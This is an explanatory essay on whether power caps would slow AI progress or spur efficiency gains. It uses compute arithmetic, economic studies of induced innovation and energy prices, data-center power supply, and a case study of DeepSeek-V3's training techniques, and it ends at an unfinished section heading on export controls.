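# Does a shortage of electricity slow AI, or does it make AI more efficient?

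## What is being claimed, and how does electricity become AI capability?

Training and running AI systems takes a lot of electricity. By mid-2026, AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts, roughly New York state's peak demand, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research organization Epoch AI. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard et al., 2026) estimates that data centers of all kinds used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024 and could use 11.8% by 2030. Supply has not kept up everywhere. *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), describes tighter supplies of gas turbines and transformers, and projects waiting for grid connections.

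A power cap is a limit on the electricity that AI data centers can draw, set by law or by the capacity of the grid. People disagree about how much a cap would slow AI. One popular view is that it would not slow it much, because a shortage gives developers a reason to get more out of each unit of power, so capability would keep rising. The usual example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose low-cost models drew wide attention.

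An early, informal version of this argument appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many people write about AI risk. In *Actually, Power Plants May Be an AI Training Bottleneck*, Lao Mein (2024) pointed out that US electricity production had been flat since 2007, at about 500 million kilowatts, while sales of Nvidia's H100 AI chip were climbing fast. At 2 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment, 5 million new chips a year from 2024 to 2026 would need 30 million kilowatts, or 6% of that production. Some readers disputed that power would run short, while another doubted that a shortage would make much difference. This reader agreed that adding hardware and electricity was the easiest way to advance at the time, but argued that if either ran short, people would put more effort into methods that need less computation. The reader thought there was plenty of room for more spending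 on that research to produce results, and that existing hardware could support much more efficient systems than anyone had yet designed. The reply gave no figures, and checking its claims requires knowing where savings could be made between the power plant and the finished model.

### From the grid to a trained model

Some of the electricity that enters a data center is used for cooling and lighting or lost in the power equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead by dividing the data center's total electricity use by the amount that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Epoch AI estimates a PUE of 1.4 for frontier AI data centers at peak operation, which means that about 71 of every 100 megawatts drawn reach the computing equipment. Network switches, ordinary processors and other components use some of that power, leaving about 41 megawatts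 for the GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of the AI calculation.

PUE more often describes an average over a year, and published averages are lower than this peak figure. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) puts the largest operators' data centers at around 1.1, where progress has stalled. The peak figure matters more for a limit on how much power a site may draw at any moment. PUE cannot fall below 1.0, and reaching that limit would give the computers 40% more power starting from 1.4, or 10% more starting from 1.1.

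The next factor is performance per watt, the computation done each second for each watt used. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. New generations of chips raise performance per watt, but only for operators who install them. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that better software improves every chip already in place, while better hardware improves only new purchases. Smith and colleagues assume that an AI server lasts five years, so a data center that replaces its machines on that schedule will lag well behind the best chip on sale.

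Chips also spend part of their time waiting for data or customers. Utilization is the fraction of a machine's maximum computing capability that it delivers. Smith and colleagues assume 80% for servers that train models and 20%, by 2030, for servers that answer users' requests. AI developers often use a stricter measure, which counts only the operations the model requires and divides them by the chip maker's advertised peak. In Smith and colleagues' central case, an idle AI server still draws 20% of its rated power.

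Multiplying these terms by the length of time the machines run gives a quantity of physical computation. What that computation buys depends on methods. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given capability, through better methods or better data. If developers can now match an older model with a third of the computation, each operation is worth three of the old ones. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by this gain since a chosen date, and the whole chain becomes:

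Effective compute = (power / PUE) × performance per watt × utilization × time × algorithmic multiplier

A site filled with H100s that draws 100 megawatts at a PUE of 1.4, for example, delivers about 71 megawatts to its computing equipment. Each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might draw 1,400 watts, including its share of the surrounding computing equipment, which works out to about 7 × 10¹¹ operations a second per watt. The site can therefore perform about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second at full utilization. At an assumed utilization of 40%, it would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, slightly more than the roughly 10²⁶ that Ostrovsky gives for training a recent frontier language model. If algorithms have become three times as efficient since the chosen starting date, the effective compute is nearly 5 × 10²⁶. With half the power, the same site would need 180 days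 to do the same work.

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives a similar but shorter equation, in which computation is the product of power, time, and efficiency. Lu splits efficiency into four factors, for the chip, the number format, the model's architecture, and the software and networking that keep the machines busy. Lu warns that this split is only heuristic because the factors interact strongly, and the same caution applies to the longer equation above. For instance, a coarser number format raises operations per watt but can make each operation less useful.

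The algorithmic multiplier is the least precise term. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter explains that using a single multiplier assumes a new method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. But some methods save more in larger training runs. For those methods, less power would reduce the multiplier as well as the physical computation.

One supply of electricity has to cover three kinds of work. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers on large amounts of data until it performs well. Inference runs a trained model to answer requests or carry out tasks. In experiments, researchers test ideas, most of which never become a product. Experiments use a large amount of computing. Ostrovsky shows that final training runs take less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*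 (2026) likewise attributes most of AI companies' spending on computation to research and development.

### Why growth rates add in logarithms

Because the terms multiply, halving the power halves effective compute if the other terms stay the same. Their annual growth factors multiply too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, though it uses dollars where the equation above uses watts. It puts annual growth at 1.5 times for computation per dollar, 2.5 times for hardware spending and 3 times for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10.

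Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum: 0.405 + 0.916 + 1.099 = 2.420, the natural logarithm of 11.25. Each term is the share of growth that comes from one source. If spending stops growing, 0.916 drops out, leaving 1.504, which corresponds to growth of 4.5 times a year. Ordinary percentages do not add up this way, and adding them gives a large error when growth is this fast.

Logarithms also suit the way capability responds to computation. Researchers track training by a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, which falls by a roughly constant proportion each time computation doubles. With the exponent that Lu uses for illustration, each doubling removes about 4% of the error that training can still remove. A cap's effect on capability therefore depends on how many doublings it prevents.

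### Three claims in one argument

The popular argument runs together three claims that need different evidence:

1. Capability rises under a power cap because performance per watt, algorithms and the other terms keep improving.
2. Scarcity makes those terms improve faster than they otherwise would.
3. Scarcity makes some of them improve more slowly.

All three can be true at once. Capability would almost certainly keep rising, at least for a while. Lu considers a developer with a constant energy budget who starts with one year's worth of computation. If efficiency doubles every two years, the developer has accumulated 9.7 times that amount after four more years, compared with 5 times if efficiency doesn't improve.

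The LessWrong reply went further and predicted that a shortage would push people toward better methods. This is plausible, since a company that cannot buy more power has more to gain from using it well. The opposite is also plausible. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers must run experiments to develop and validate new algorithms, so restricting computation may slow algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records disagreement among experts over whether energy constraints and a shortage of good data will force fundamental changes in how developers work.

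Efficiency gains that would have happened anyway can look just like gains caused by scarcity. Suppose that without a cap on power, power would double every year, performance per watt would grow 1.4 times and algorithmic efficiency 3 times. (The first two rates are close to what Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports for frontier training and AI hardware; the third is the rate that Genewein and colleagues use.) Effective compute would then grow 2 × 1.4 × 3 = 8.4 times a year. If a cap held power flat and changed nothing else, effective compute would still grow 4.2 times a year. Growth in power would fall by 100%, but growth in effective compute, measured in natural logarithms, would fall by only a third, from 2.13 to 1.44.

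In the capped example, AI advances at two-thirds of its old pace with no additional electricity because the other terms keep improving at their usual rate. The shortage doesn't speed up any of them. So if AI progress slows proportionally less than power growth does, that isn't evidence that the shortage spurred efficiency improvements.

Testing whether scarcity makes AI more efficient requires comparing the capped world with the same world without a cap. After one year, the capped developers have half the effective compute they would have had. After three years they have an eighth, the same ratio by which their power has fallen behind. There would be evidence that scarcity improves efficiency only if the gap in effective compute were narrower than the gap in power. The question is hard to answer from trends alone because nobody observes the uncapped world. The IEA reports, for example, that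 power use per AI task is falling faster than efficiency has ever improved in the history of energy, in the same period in which physical bottlenecks have tightened. This is equally consistent with scarcity driving efficiency and with gains that were coming anyway.

### Baseline gains, induced gains and the offset share

Baseline gains are the efficiency improvements that would have come without a power shortage. They are probably large. Lu cites an estimate by Hernandez and Brown that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, when US electricity demand was flat and AI was a tiny part of it. Lu also argues that each further step in capability takes disproportionately more computation, so developers need repeated efficiency gains to keep advancing at an acceptable cost, even without a power shortage.

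Induced gains are the improvements that happen only because power is short. The power shortfall is the ratio of the power developers would otherwise have had to the power they get. The offset share measures how much induced gains matter, as the fraction of the shortfall, measured in logarithms, that they compensate for.

Suppose power would have doubled over some period but stays flat, a shortfall of a factor of 2. Suppose also that the shortage leads engineers to find efficiency gains they would not otherwise have found in that period, and that these raise effective compute by a factor of 1.2. Developers then have 60% of the effective compute they would have had without the shortage, rather than 50%. The offset share is ln 1.2 / ln 2, or about 26%.

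An efficiency gain of 1.2 closes about a quarter of a twofold gap, because efficiency gains compound and four successive gains of 1.2 multiply to 2.07. Dividing the 0.2 gained by the 1.0 missing gives only 20% because it ignores this compounding. The calculation excludes baseline gains, which developers would have had with or without the shortage. Counting them as a response to the shortage would overstate the offset, possibly by a great deal.

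The same arithmetic applies to losses. If a lack of computation for experiments leaves algorithms 10% less efficient than they would have been, the combined factor is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and the net offset falls to 11%. If the loss exceeds one-sixth, the net offset is negative, and the cap reduces developers' effective compute by more than the missing power alone would have.

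## When does a power shortage make efficiency worth paying for?

Economists have long argued that scarcity spurs invention, an idea they call induced innovation. John Hicks set it out in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), where he wrote that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, the change is "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", meaning invention that uses less of the expensive input. Hicks was thinking of labor, and much of the research since has asked whether high wages lead firms to develop labor-saving machines, but the same reasoning applies to electricity.

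Inventors also care about how many customers they will have. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, modeled how they choose which input to work on and found two opposing effects. An invention that saves a scarce input can sell for more because the input is expensive (the price effect), but one that works with an abundant input can sell more copies (the market size effect). Which effect is stronger depends on how easily one input can replace the other. Acemoglu (2016), in *Economic Growth Lectures 12 and 13*, expects the market size effect to be stronger in many cases, so scarcity does not automatically attract innovation.

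Chips and electricity are poor substitutes, since a chip without power does nothing. When two inputs are this hard to substitute, a shortage of one raises its price proportionally more than it reduces its quantity. Total spending on the scarce input rises, and the market for inventions that save it grows. But a cap on power also shrinks the market for chips. Chip designers spread the cost of each new design over all the chips they sell, and customers with half the power can run roughly half as many. A cap could therefore reduce total spending on chip design while directing a larger share of it toward saving power.

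Research effort is limited, so a power shortage that steers engineers toward efficiency also takes them away from other work. Engineers who spend a year cutting a chip's power draw can't spend that year making the chip cheaper. Any estimate of the efficiency gains caused by a shortage has to subtract what those engineers would otherwise have produced.

### Expensive power and rationed power

How hard companies work to save power depends on what the savings are worth to them. A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which at an assumed price of 8 cents each costs about $0.7 billion. The computing costs far more. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview, says that a gigawatt of AI capacity rents for roughly $10 billion a year, while his interviewer gives a range of $10 billion to $13 billion. (Patel founded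 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers.)

Doubling the price of electricity would therefore add only 5% to 7% to the cost of computing. Patel counts only the power that reaches the servers, and adding his 20% to 30% for overhead makes the increase 6% to 9%. He gets a similar answer for a single chip. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and doubling the price of power would raise that to $1.50. Patel says he wouldn't care about the extra ten cents, because better models are making each hour of computing worth much more.

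When power is rationed and a company cannot buy another gigawatt at any price, it loses the computing that the gigawatt would have run. That computing rents for 14 to 19 times what the electricity costs. The value of one more unit of power to such a company, called the shadow price, can be far above the price on the bill.

Patel's figures for the H100 allow a rough estimate of the most a company could pay for electricity. The chip and the equipment around it draw 1,400 watts, which costs 11 cents an hour, and everything else costs $1.29 an hour. Patel reports that some AI developers have signed contracts to rent H100s at up to $2.40 an hour. He attributes the high rents to a shortage of chips and slow deployment, so they are only a stand-in for what computing might cost if power were the scarce input. At that rent, a company that still has to buy the chip could pay up to $1.11 for an hour's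 electricity, or 79 cents per kilowatt-hour.

A company with idle chips could pay even more for power, up to $1.71 per kilowatt-hour, because it has already spent nearly all of the $1.29. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the largest cloud companies were in this position because they could not get enough electricity for the chips they already had.

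The table uses these numbers to compare two kinds of saving, both in cents per chip-hour. One cuts the electricity needed for the same computation by a tenth, for example through better cooling. The other cuts the computation needed for the same result by a tenth, for example through a better algorithm.

| Situation | Value of using a tenth less electricity | Value of using a tenth less computation |
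|---|---|---|
| Unlimited power at 8 cents | 1 cent | 14 cents |
| Unlimited power at 16 cents | 2 cents | 15 cents |
| Rationed power, company must buy more chips | 11 cents | 24 cents |
| Rationed power, company has idle chips | 24 cents | 24 cents |

Rationing makes a saving in electricity ten to twenty times more valuable, but a saving in computation only about 1.7 times more valuable, because computation was already expensive. A power shortage therefore pushes developers toward better algorithms less than is popularly argued, since they already had most of that incentive. The incentive grows much more for improvements that save electricity and little else, such as a chip that costs more to make but draws less power.

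A severe cap could push rents well above $2.40, which would make both kinds of saving more valuable. But the value of using less computation would rise only in proportion to the rent.

### What energy prices did to other technologies

The best evidence on induced innovation comes from the oil shocks of the 1970s and the decades around them. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 2002) tested Hicks's idea on US patents from 1970 to 1994. According to a 1999 draft of the paper, Popp collected energy patents by American inventors outside government, sorted them by technology, and dated each one by its application date. He measured energy patents as a share of all successful applications, so that a general boom in patenting would not look like a response to energy prices. He also used citations between patents to estimate how much useful knowledge inventors in each field had to build on.

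In *Lessons From Patents*, Popp (2003) found that across 11 technologies, each 1% rise in energy prices eventually raised patenting by about 0.35%, so a doubling of prices would bring roughly 28% more patents. More than half of the effect came within five years. Patenting grew much faster in some fields, such as solar energy, where inventors applied for 10 patents in 1972 and 218 in 1975. Ley, Stucki and Woerter found a very similar response in 18 OECD countries over 30 years, where energy prices 10% higher over the previous five years were associated with 3.4% more green innovations.

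Patenting in most of the technologies Popp studied peaked in the late 1970s, before energy prices peaked in 1981. He attributes this to diminishing returns. Later patents in a field were less likely to be cited, which suggests that inventors had used up the better opportunities. In the 1999 draft, he adds that some of the early patents on new sources of energy probably came from inventors who already knew how to do these things and had been waiting for energy to become expensive enough. A power shortage in AI might produce the same pattern, with a quick burst of gains from known methods and slower progress afterward.

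Patents measure effort, though, and most have little commercial value. Popp's work on 13 energy-intensive industries comes closer to measuring the energy saved. He estimates that new technology accounted for about a third of the change in energy use after a change in price, and that the rest came from firms substituting other inputs for energy.

Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1999), studied products instead of patents. They used data on more than 1,400 air conditioners and water heaters, mostly from old Sears catalogs, to estimate which combinations of cost and energy use manufacturers could achieve each year. This let them separate the effects of energy prices and efficiency standards from improvements that would have happened anyway.

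| | Room air conditioners | Central air conditioners | Gas water heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the data | 735 | 275 | 415 |
| Years covered | 1958–1993 | 1967–1988 | 1962–1993 |
| Gain in efficiency after 1973 | 29.7% | 58.9% | 11.2% |
| Share due to energy prices | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| Share due to efficiency standards | 24% | No standards in this period | 68% |
| Share due to neither | 43% | 62% | −10% |

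The shares don't add up to 100% because the effects interact. Some of the estimates are also imprecise. For room air conditioners, energy prices account for 8.2 percentage points of the gain, with a standard error of 5.0. For both kinds of air conditioner, the largest part of the improvement did not come from prices or standards. Such baseline gains are probably even more important in AI. Epoch AI reports that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more efficient each year, compared with 1% to 3% for air conditioners over the full period.

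Newell and colleagues also found that energy prices had no detectable effect on the overall pace of innovation. Prices did change its direction, making efficiency cheaper to add to air conditioners, though not to water heaters. They also changed which of the feasible models Sears offered, so much of the apparent invention was selection from designs that engineers already knew how to build. Prices influenced the selection of room air conditioners and water heaters much more after the government required energy labels, probably because buyers could then see what they would save, information that data center operators already have.

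*Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) provides evidence that energy savings slowed other improvements. It studied the whole US economy and found that firms could do very little in the short run to replace energy with capital or labor, but could do a lot over longer periods because technology changed. The 2019 working paper describes energy-saving technology as dormant for decades before it took off after the oil shocks. Over the same period, improvement in the use of capital and labor slowed, and in general the two kinds of improvement moved in opposite directions.

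Their model holds total research fixed, so more progress in one direction means less in another. The size of the trade-off depends on each input's share of costs. If energy accounts for 7% of costs, their long-run estimate, then giving up one percentage point of annual growth in the efficiency of capital and labor would add about 13 points to annual growth in energy efficiency. This supports the view that an economy can adapt to scarcity over decades. The model projects long-run consumption growth of about 1.9% a year, only somewhat lower than in the past.

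The historical evidence suggests that trade-off exists but doesn't prove it. Hassler and colleagues infer the state of technology from prices, output and energy use, so their measure would also count a shift toward products that need less energy as energy-saving progress. The 1970s slowdown in productivity growth may have had other causes. AI companies have also been adding researchers, so their total research effort isn't fixed.

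AI companies may still struggle to move their researchers into work on saving power. *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (Dugoua and Gerarden, 2023) found that very few inventors hold patents on both clean and dirty energy technologies. It estimates that raising natural gas prices by the social cost of carbon would increase clean patenting by about a third, mostly through more work by people already in the field. If AI is similar, a power shortage would get more out of the engineers who already work on power and cooling. It would pull fewer people away from improving models, but the efficiency gains would also be smaller.

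All of these studies measured responses to prices, which moved much less than a shadow price could. In Newell and colleagues' data, the relative price of electricity rose by 24% between 1973 and 1993. Applying Popp's estimate to a tenfold price increase would give 2.3 times as many patents, but an increase that large is far outside the range he observed, and diminishing returns would probably set in well before prices rose that much.

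### Places that have rationed data centers

A better test would compare data centers under rationing with similar ones that could buy all the power they wanted. Singapore is an obvious candidate because its government paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, but the pause alone can't isolate the effect of scarcity, because data centers everywhere were adopting better equipment during those years. A pause also prevents companies from building the most modern sites, which could make a country's average efficiency look worse even if existing operators were trying harder. If a government sets efficiency standards when it resumes approvals, the standards will have their own effect, as they did for air conditioners.

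The other difficulty is that companies can build elsewhere. Patel lists Singapore's neighbors Malaysia and Indonesia among the countries where data center construction is now moving much faster. A researcher who looked only at Singapore would miss any computing that had moved abroad.

Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, has a softer form of rationing, with waits of up to seven years for electricity, according to CSIS. Companies have kept expanding there for the fiber connections and closeness to users. For work such as training, where location matters less, developers have looked for states that can supply power sooner. CSIS cites SemiAnalysis data showing that 29 states are on course to more than double their data center capacity. Louisiana and Mississippi, which had no data center capacity, have recently attracted projects of several gigawatts.

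This shows that many companies facing a local shortage would rather move, but not whether operators in Virginia became more efficient than they would otherwise have been.

### Finding more power

Companies can also generate their own electricity. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faced a long wait for grid power in Memphis, it rented portable gas generators. CSIS notes that these cost far more to run per unit of electricity than a large power plant on the grid. xAI paid more because the generators were available immediately.

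By Patel's figures, paying more for generators that can start running sooner is often a good deal. A combined-cycle gas plant, the cheapest and most efficient kind, costs about $1,500 per kilowatt to build. He thinks data centers can afford alternatives that cost up to $3,500 per kilowatt. For a gigawatt, the difference is $2 billion. A gigawatt of computing brings in that much rent in 8 to 10 weeks, before fuel and other costs. So a company with chips ready to install could pay more than twice as much for its generators and still come out ahead if they got the site running a few months sooner.

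Over ten years of continuous running, $3,500 per kilowatt works out to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour before interest and fuel. That puts on-site power closer to the 16-cent case in the earlier table than to the 79-cent one. A company that can buy generators at that price has no reason to pay much more to save electricity, so the shortage works like a moderate price increase and gives it only a weak incentive to save power.

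CSIS found that the main turbine manufacturers had orders stretching past 2028, so a gas plant ordered in 2025 was unlikely to be running before 2030. Patel agrees that only three companies make combined-cycle turbines, but says SemiAnalysis is tracking 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment. Data centers have ordered hundreds of gigawatts from them. The options include converted aircraft engines, ship engines and fuel cells, as well as solar panels with batteries. Patel expects on-site generation to supply about half of the capacity that data centers add toward the end of the decade.

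A shortage of workers could be harder to get around. Patel's interviewer pointed out that about 5,000 people were working on a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts would take about 400,000 people, and the United States has only about 800,000 electricians. Patel agreed that labor was a huge constraint. He expects builders to respond by having factories, mostly in Asia, assemble large sections of each data center and ship them to the site.

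There may also be more room on the existing grid. Grid operators build enough capacity for the hottest day of the summer, and much of it sits idle the rest of the year. Patel estimates that adding batteries and plants that run only at peak times could free about 20% of the US grid, or roughly 200 gigawatts, though he warns that the regulation would be difficult. Data centers could also free capacity by using less power during peak hours. CSIS says there is effectively no spare capacity nationally, but it is describing the hours of highest demand, while Patel is mostly describing the other hours.

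A company that can't get enough power in one place could also split a training run across several. Epoch AI published a plan in October 2025 for a 10-gigawatt run spread over about a dozen sites, thousands of kilometers apart. Epoch expects developers to build individual sites of several gigawatts before they try this.

### Is power the limit at all?

An extra gigawatt is worth little if some other input runs out first, because there is nothing to plug into it. So the incentive to save power depends on whether power is the input that limits AI companies, and experts disagree about whether it is.

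CSIS argues that electricity is the tightest constraint on US computing capacity. US generating capacity grew by 172 gigawatts between 2010 and the mid-2020s, but CSIS thinks this is misleading because much of the new capacity was wind and solar, which grid planners can count on less when demand is highest. PJM, the largest US grid operator, counts 95% of a nuclear plant's capacity and 78% of a gas plant's, but only 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. When CSIS applied these percentages to the whole country, the growth disappeared. It concluded that each new gigawatt of data center demand needs a gigawatt of new dependable supply in the same region.

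Patel expects the US to find the power. He thinks that by 2030 the main limit will be the supply of lithography machines from ASML, the Dutch company whose equipment prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Generators are much simpler than these machines, and many more companies can make them. Epoch AI made a similar argument in a December 2025 newsletter, saying that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

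Growth since then has been fast. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. In September 2026, it reported that the capacity of the largest single site had been doubling every ten months since mid-2024. Such fast growth would be unlikely during a severe national power shortage. Still, capacity might have grown faster with more electricity. OpenAI's Stargate project, for instance, had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026 out of more than 9 planned by 2029, though we can't tell from that gap alone how much of the wait is for power.

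Part of the disagreement is about timing. CSIS was writing in 2025 about companies that needed electricity immediately and faced years of waiting, while Patel is mostly asking whether supply can catch up by the end of the decade. Both rely on SemiAnalysis data and describe companies paying extra for generators to avoid the wait. Patel himself says that slow deployment, as well as the chip shortage, is keeping rents high.

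CSIS is probably right that a lack of power delays many individual projects, and the IEA's reports of scarce turbines and transformers support this. For the US industry as a whole, though, the evidence as of late 2026 better fits the view of Patel and Epoch AI. Companies are paying more and waiting longer for power, but they are still getting a lot of it.

### When companies save power and when they build turbines

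A company short of power will compare the cost of saving it with the cost of getting more. For example, a one-gigawatt site might be able to cut its electricity use by a tenth without losing any computing. If the company can buy generators at $3,500 per kilowatt, replacing that tenth would cost $350 million plus fuel, so the efficiency project is worthwhile only if it costs less. If the company can't get more power at all, the same project is worth $0.7 billion to $1.5 billion a year, based on the H100 figures.

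Companies waiting for a grid connection can usually get power another way, by building their own plant or moving to another state. A legal cap would push them to use electricity more efficiently instead, but only if it covers on-site generation and applies everywhere they might realistically build. If it covered only grid electricity, companies would mostly respond by buying gas turbines to generate their own.

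Companies would also have to expect a shortage to last before they made large investments in efficiency. Newell and colleagues cite estimates that redesigning a single appliance took one and a half to two years, and a whole product line longer. New AI chips also take years to develop, so a company that expects to have enough power in two years has little reason to pay for a new design, though it might still improve its cooling or use methods it already knows about. Popp assumes in his model that companies predict energy prices from a weighted average of past prices, so a brief spike has much less effect than a long period of high prices.

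In late 2026, most AI companies with a power problem can still solve it by paying more, waiting or going elsewhere. They are likely to put more effort into turbines and new locations than into extra work on efficiency. A strict and lasting cap on their electricity use would give them a much stronger incentive to save, but the studies of air conditioners, patents and oil shocks don't show how much AI companies could save.

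## What did DeepSeek's low-cost models show?

People who argue that scarcity makes AI more efficient usually point to DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou. In October 2022, the US government began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, so DeepSeek could not freely buy the chips its American competitors were buying. In December 2024, it released a language model called V3, which it said performed about as well as leading US models after a training run that cost $5.6 million. In January 2025, it released R1, which added training in step-by-step reasoning to V3 and attracted far more attention.

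The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made to comply with the export rules. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million.

That figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes salaries and the cost of running the finished model for users. The experiments were substantial. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe testing each technique on smaller models before using it in V3, including one model with 230 billion parameters, a third the size of V3. If the final run took less than a quarter of DeepSeek's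 research computing, as final runs did at the developers Ostrovsky studied, the research computing behind V3 was worth more than $22 million.

### How V3 saves computation, memory and time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It does so using parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A dense model uses every parameter for every token. V3 is a mixture of experts, so most of its parameters sit in separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In a typical layer, a small router scores 256 experts and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and one additional expert handles every token. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token.

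This saves a great deal of computation, but all 671 billion parameters still have to be in memory. They are spread over many chips, and each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts. The load also has to stay even, or chips with rarely used experts would sit idle. DeepSeek balances the load during training by lowering the router's scores for overloaded experts and raising them for underused ones.

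Multi-head latent attention saves memory. To write each new token, a model uses numbers called keys and values from all the earlier tokens, which it stores to avoid recalculating them. DeepSeek compresses these into a much smaller set. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta. For a 100,000-token document, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52. This mainly helps when the model is answering users, because each chip can handle more requests at once, so it explains little of V3's low training cost.

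An 8-bit number takes half as much memory as a 16-bit number, and a chip can in theory calculate with it twice as fast, but rounding errors can build up during training. To limit these errors, DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so that one unusually large value wouldn't ruin the precision of all the others, and regularly moved running totals to a more precise part of the chip. In its tests, the model's loss stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit training.

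The last major technique saves time by overlapping communication with calculation. V3's experts sit on different servers, and moving data between them took about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe that keeps two batches of work going at once, so the chips can calculate on one while data for the other is in transit. With perfect overlap, training would run about twice as fast as if the chips calculated and communicated in turn. The drawback is that the chips must hold two copies of the model's parameters.

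### The comparison with Llama

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. For V3, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Llama 3.1 405B used all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. If Meta trained it on about 15.2 trillion tokens, the total is 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

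The table combines these estimates with the chip-hours that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports for both models.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training operations | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million (H100) | 2.788 million (H800) |
| Operations per second on each chip | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ |

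V3 needed about 11 times less computation. Almost all of that comes from using fewer parameters for each token, since 405 divided by 37 is 10.9. (Zhao and colleagues use a more detailed count that includes the work of looking back at earlier tokens, and get a ratio of 9.8 per token.)

The last row is more surprising. Each of DeepSeek's chips did about as much useful work per second as each of Meta's, even though DeepSeek used faster 8-bit calculations and had its chips do most of their communication while they were calculating. These techniques probably only made up for DeepSeek's slower chip connections and a model that has to move a lot of data around.

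Llama is also an easy model to beat on efficiency because it did not use a mixture-of-experts design. Such designs were well known by 2024, and DeepSeek's technical report cites GShard, an example from 2021. A developer that already used this approach would have saved far less than 11-fold by copying V3.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* takes V3 as a sign that algorithmic improvements could keep raising capability even if advances in computing suddenly stopped. That is plausible, but it doesn't depend on whether the chip restrictions contributed to V3's efficiency.

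### A shortage of chips

DeepSeek was short of chips, but it is unlikely to have been short of electricity for a training run of this size. If each of V3's chips and its equipment drew 1,400 watts, Patel's figure for an H100, together they would have drawn about 3 megawatts before cooling. The whole run would have used 3.9 million kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about $310,000, or less than 6% of the published cost.

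Some of what DeepSeek did would also help a company short of electricity, because a model that needs a tenth of the calculations uses roughly a tenth of the electricity on any given chip. But a company that can't get chips will keep its old ones running even if they waste power, while a company that can't get power has good reason to replace them. So DeepSeek's experience is some evidence about how developers economize on computation, but very weak evidence about how fast a power shortage would improve performance per watt.

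It's also hard to tell which of DeepSeek's techniques the chip restrictions caused. The best candidates are those that deal with the H800's slow connections. Data moves between H800s in the same server at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. Zhao and colleagues say this is why they avoided tensor parallelism during training. Tensor parallelism splits each calculation across several chips, which then have to exchange data constantly. They also present DualPipe, and a rule that sends each token to no more than four servers, as responses to the H800's limits.

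Even some of these would have been useful without the restrictions. Connections between servers are much slower than those inside them, and a mixture-of-experts model sends a lot of data between servers whichever chip it uses. According to the technical report, DualPipe has advantages even where communication isn't a heavy burden.

The other techniques are harder to connect to export controls. Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, according to Zhao and colleagues, though no large open model had used it before V3. Multi-head latent attention came from a young researcher at DeepSeek. In a July 2024 interview, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the researcher had reviewed how attention methods were evolving and decided to design an alternative, which a team then spent months getting to work.

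### Did the export controls cause the innovation?

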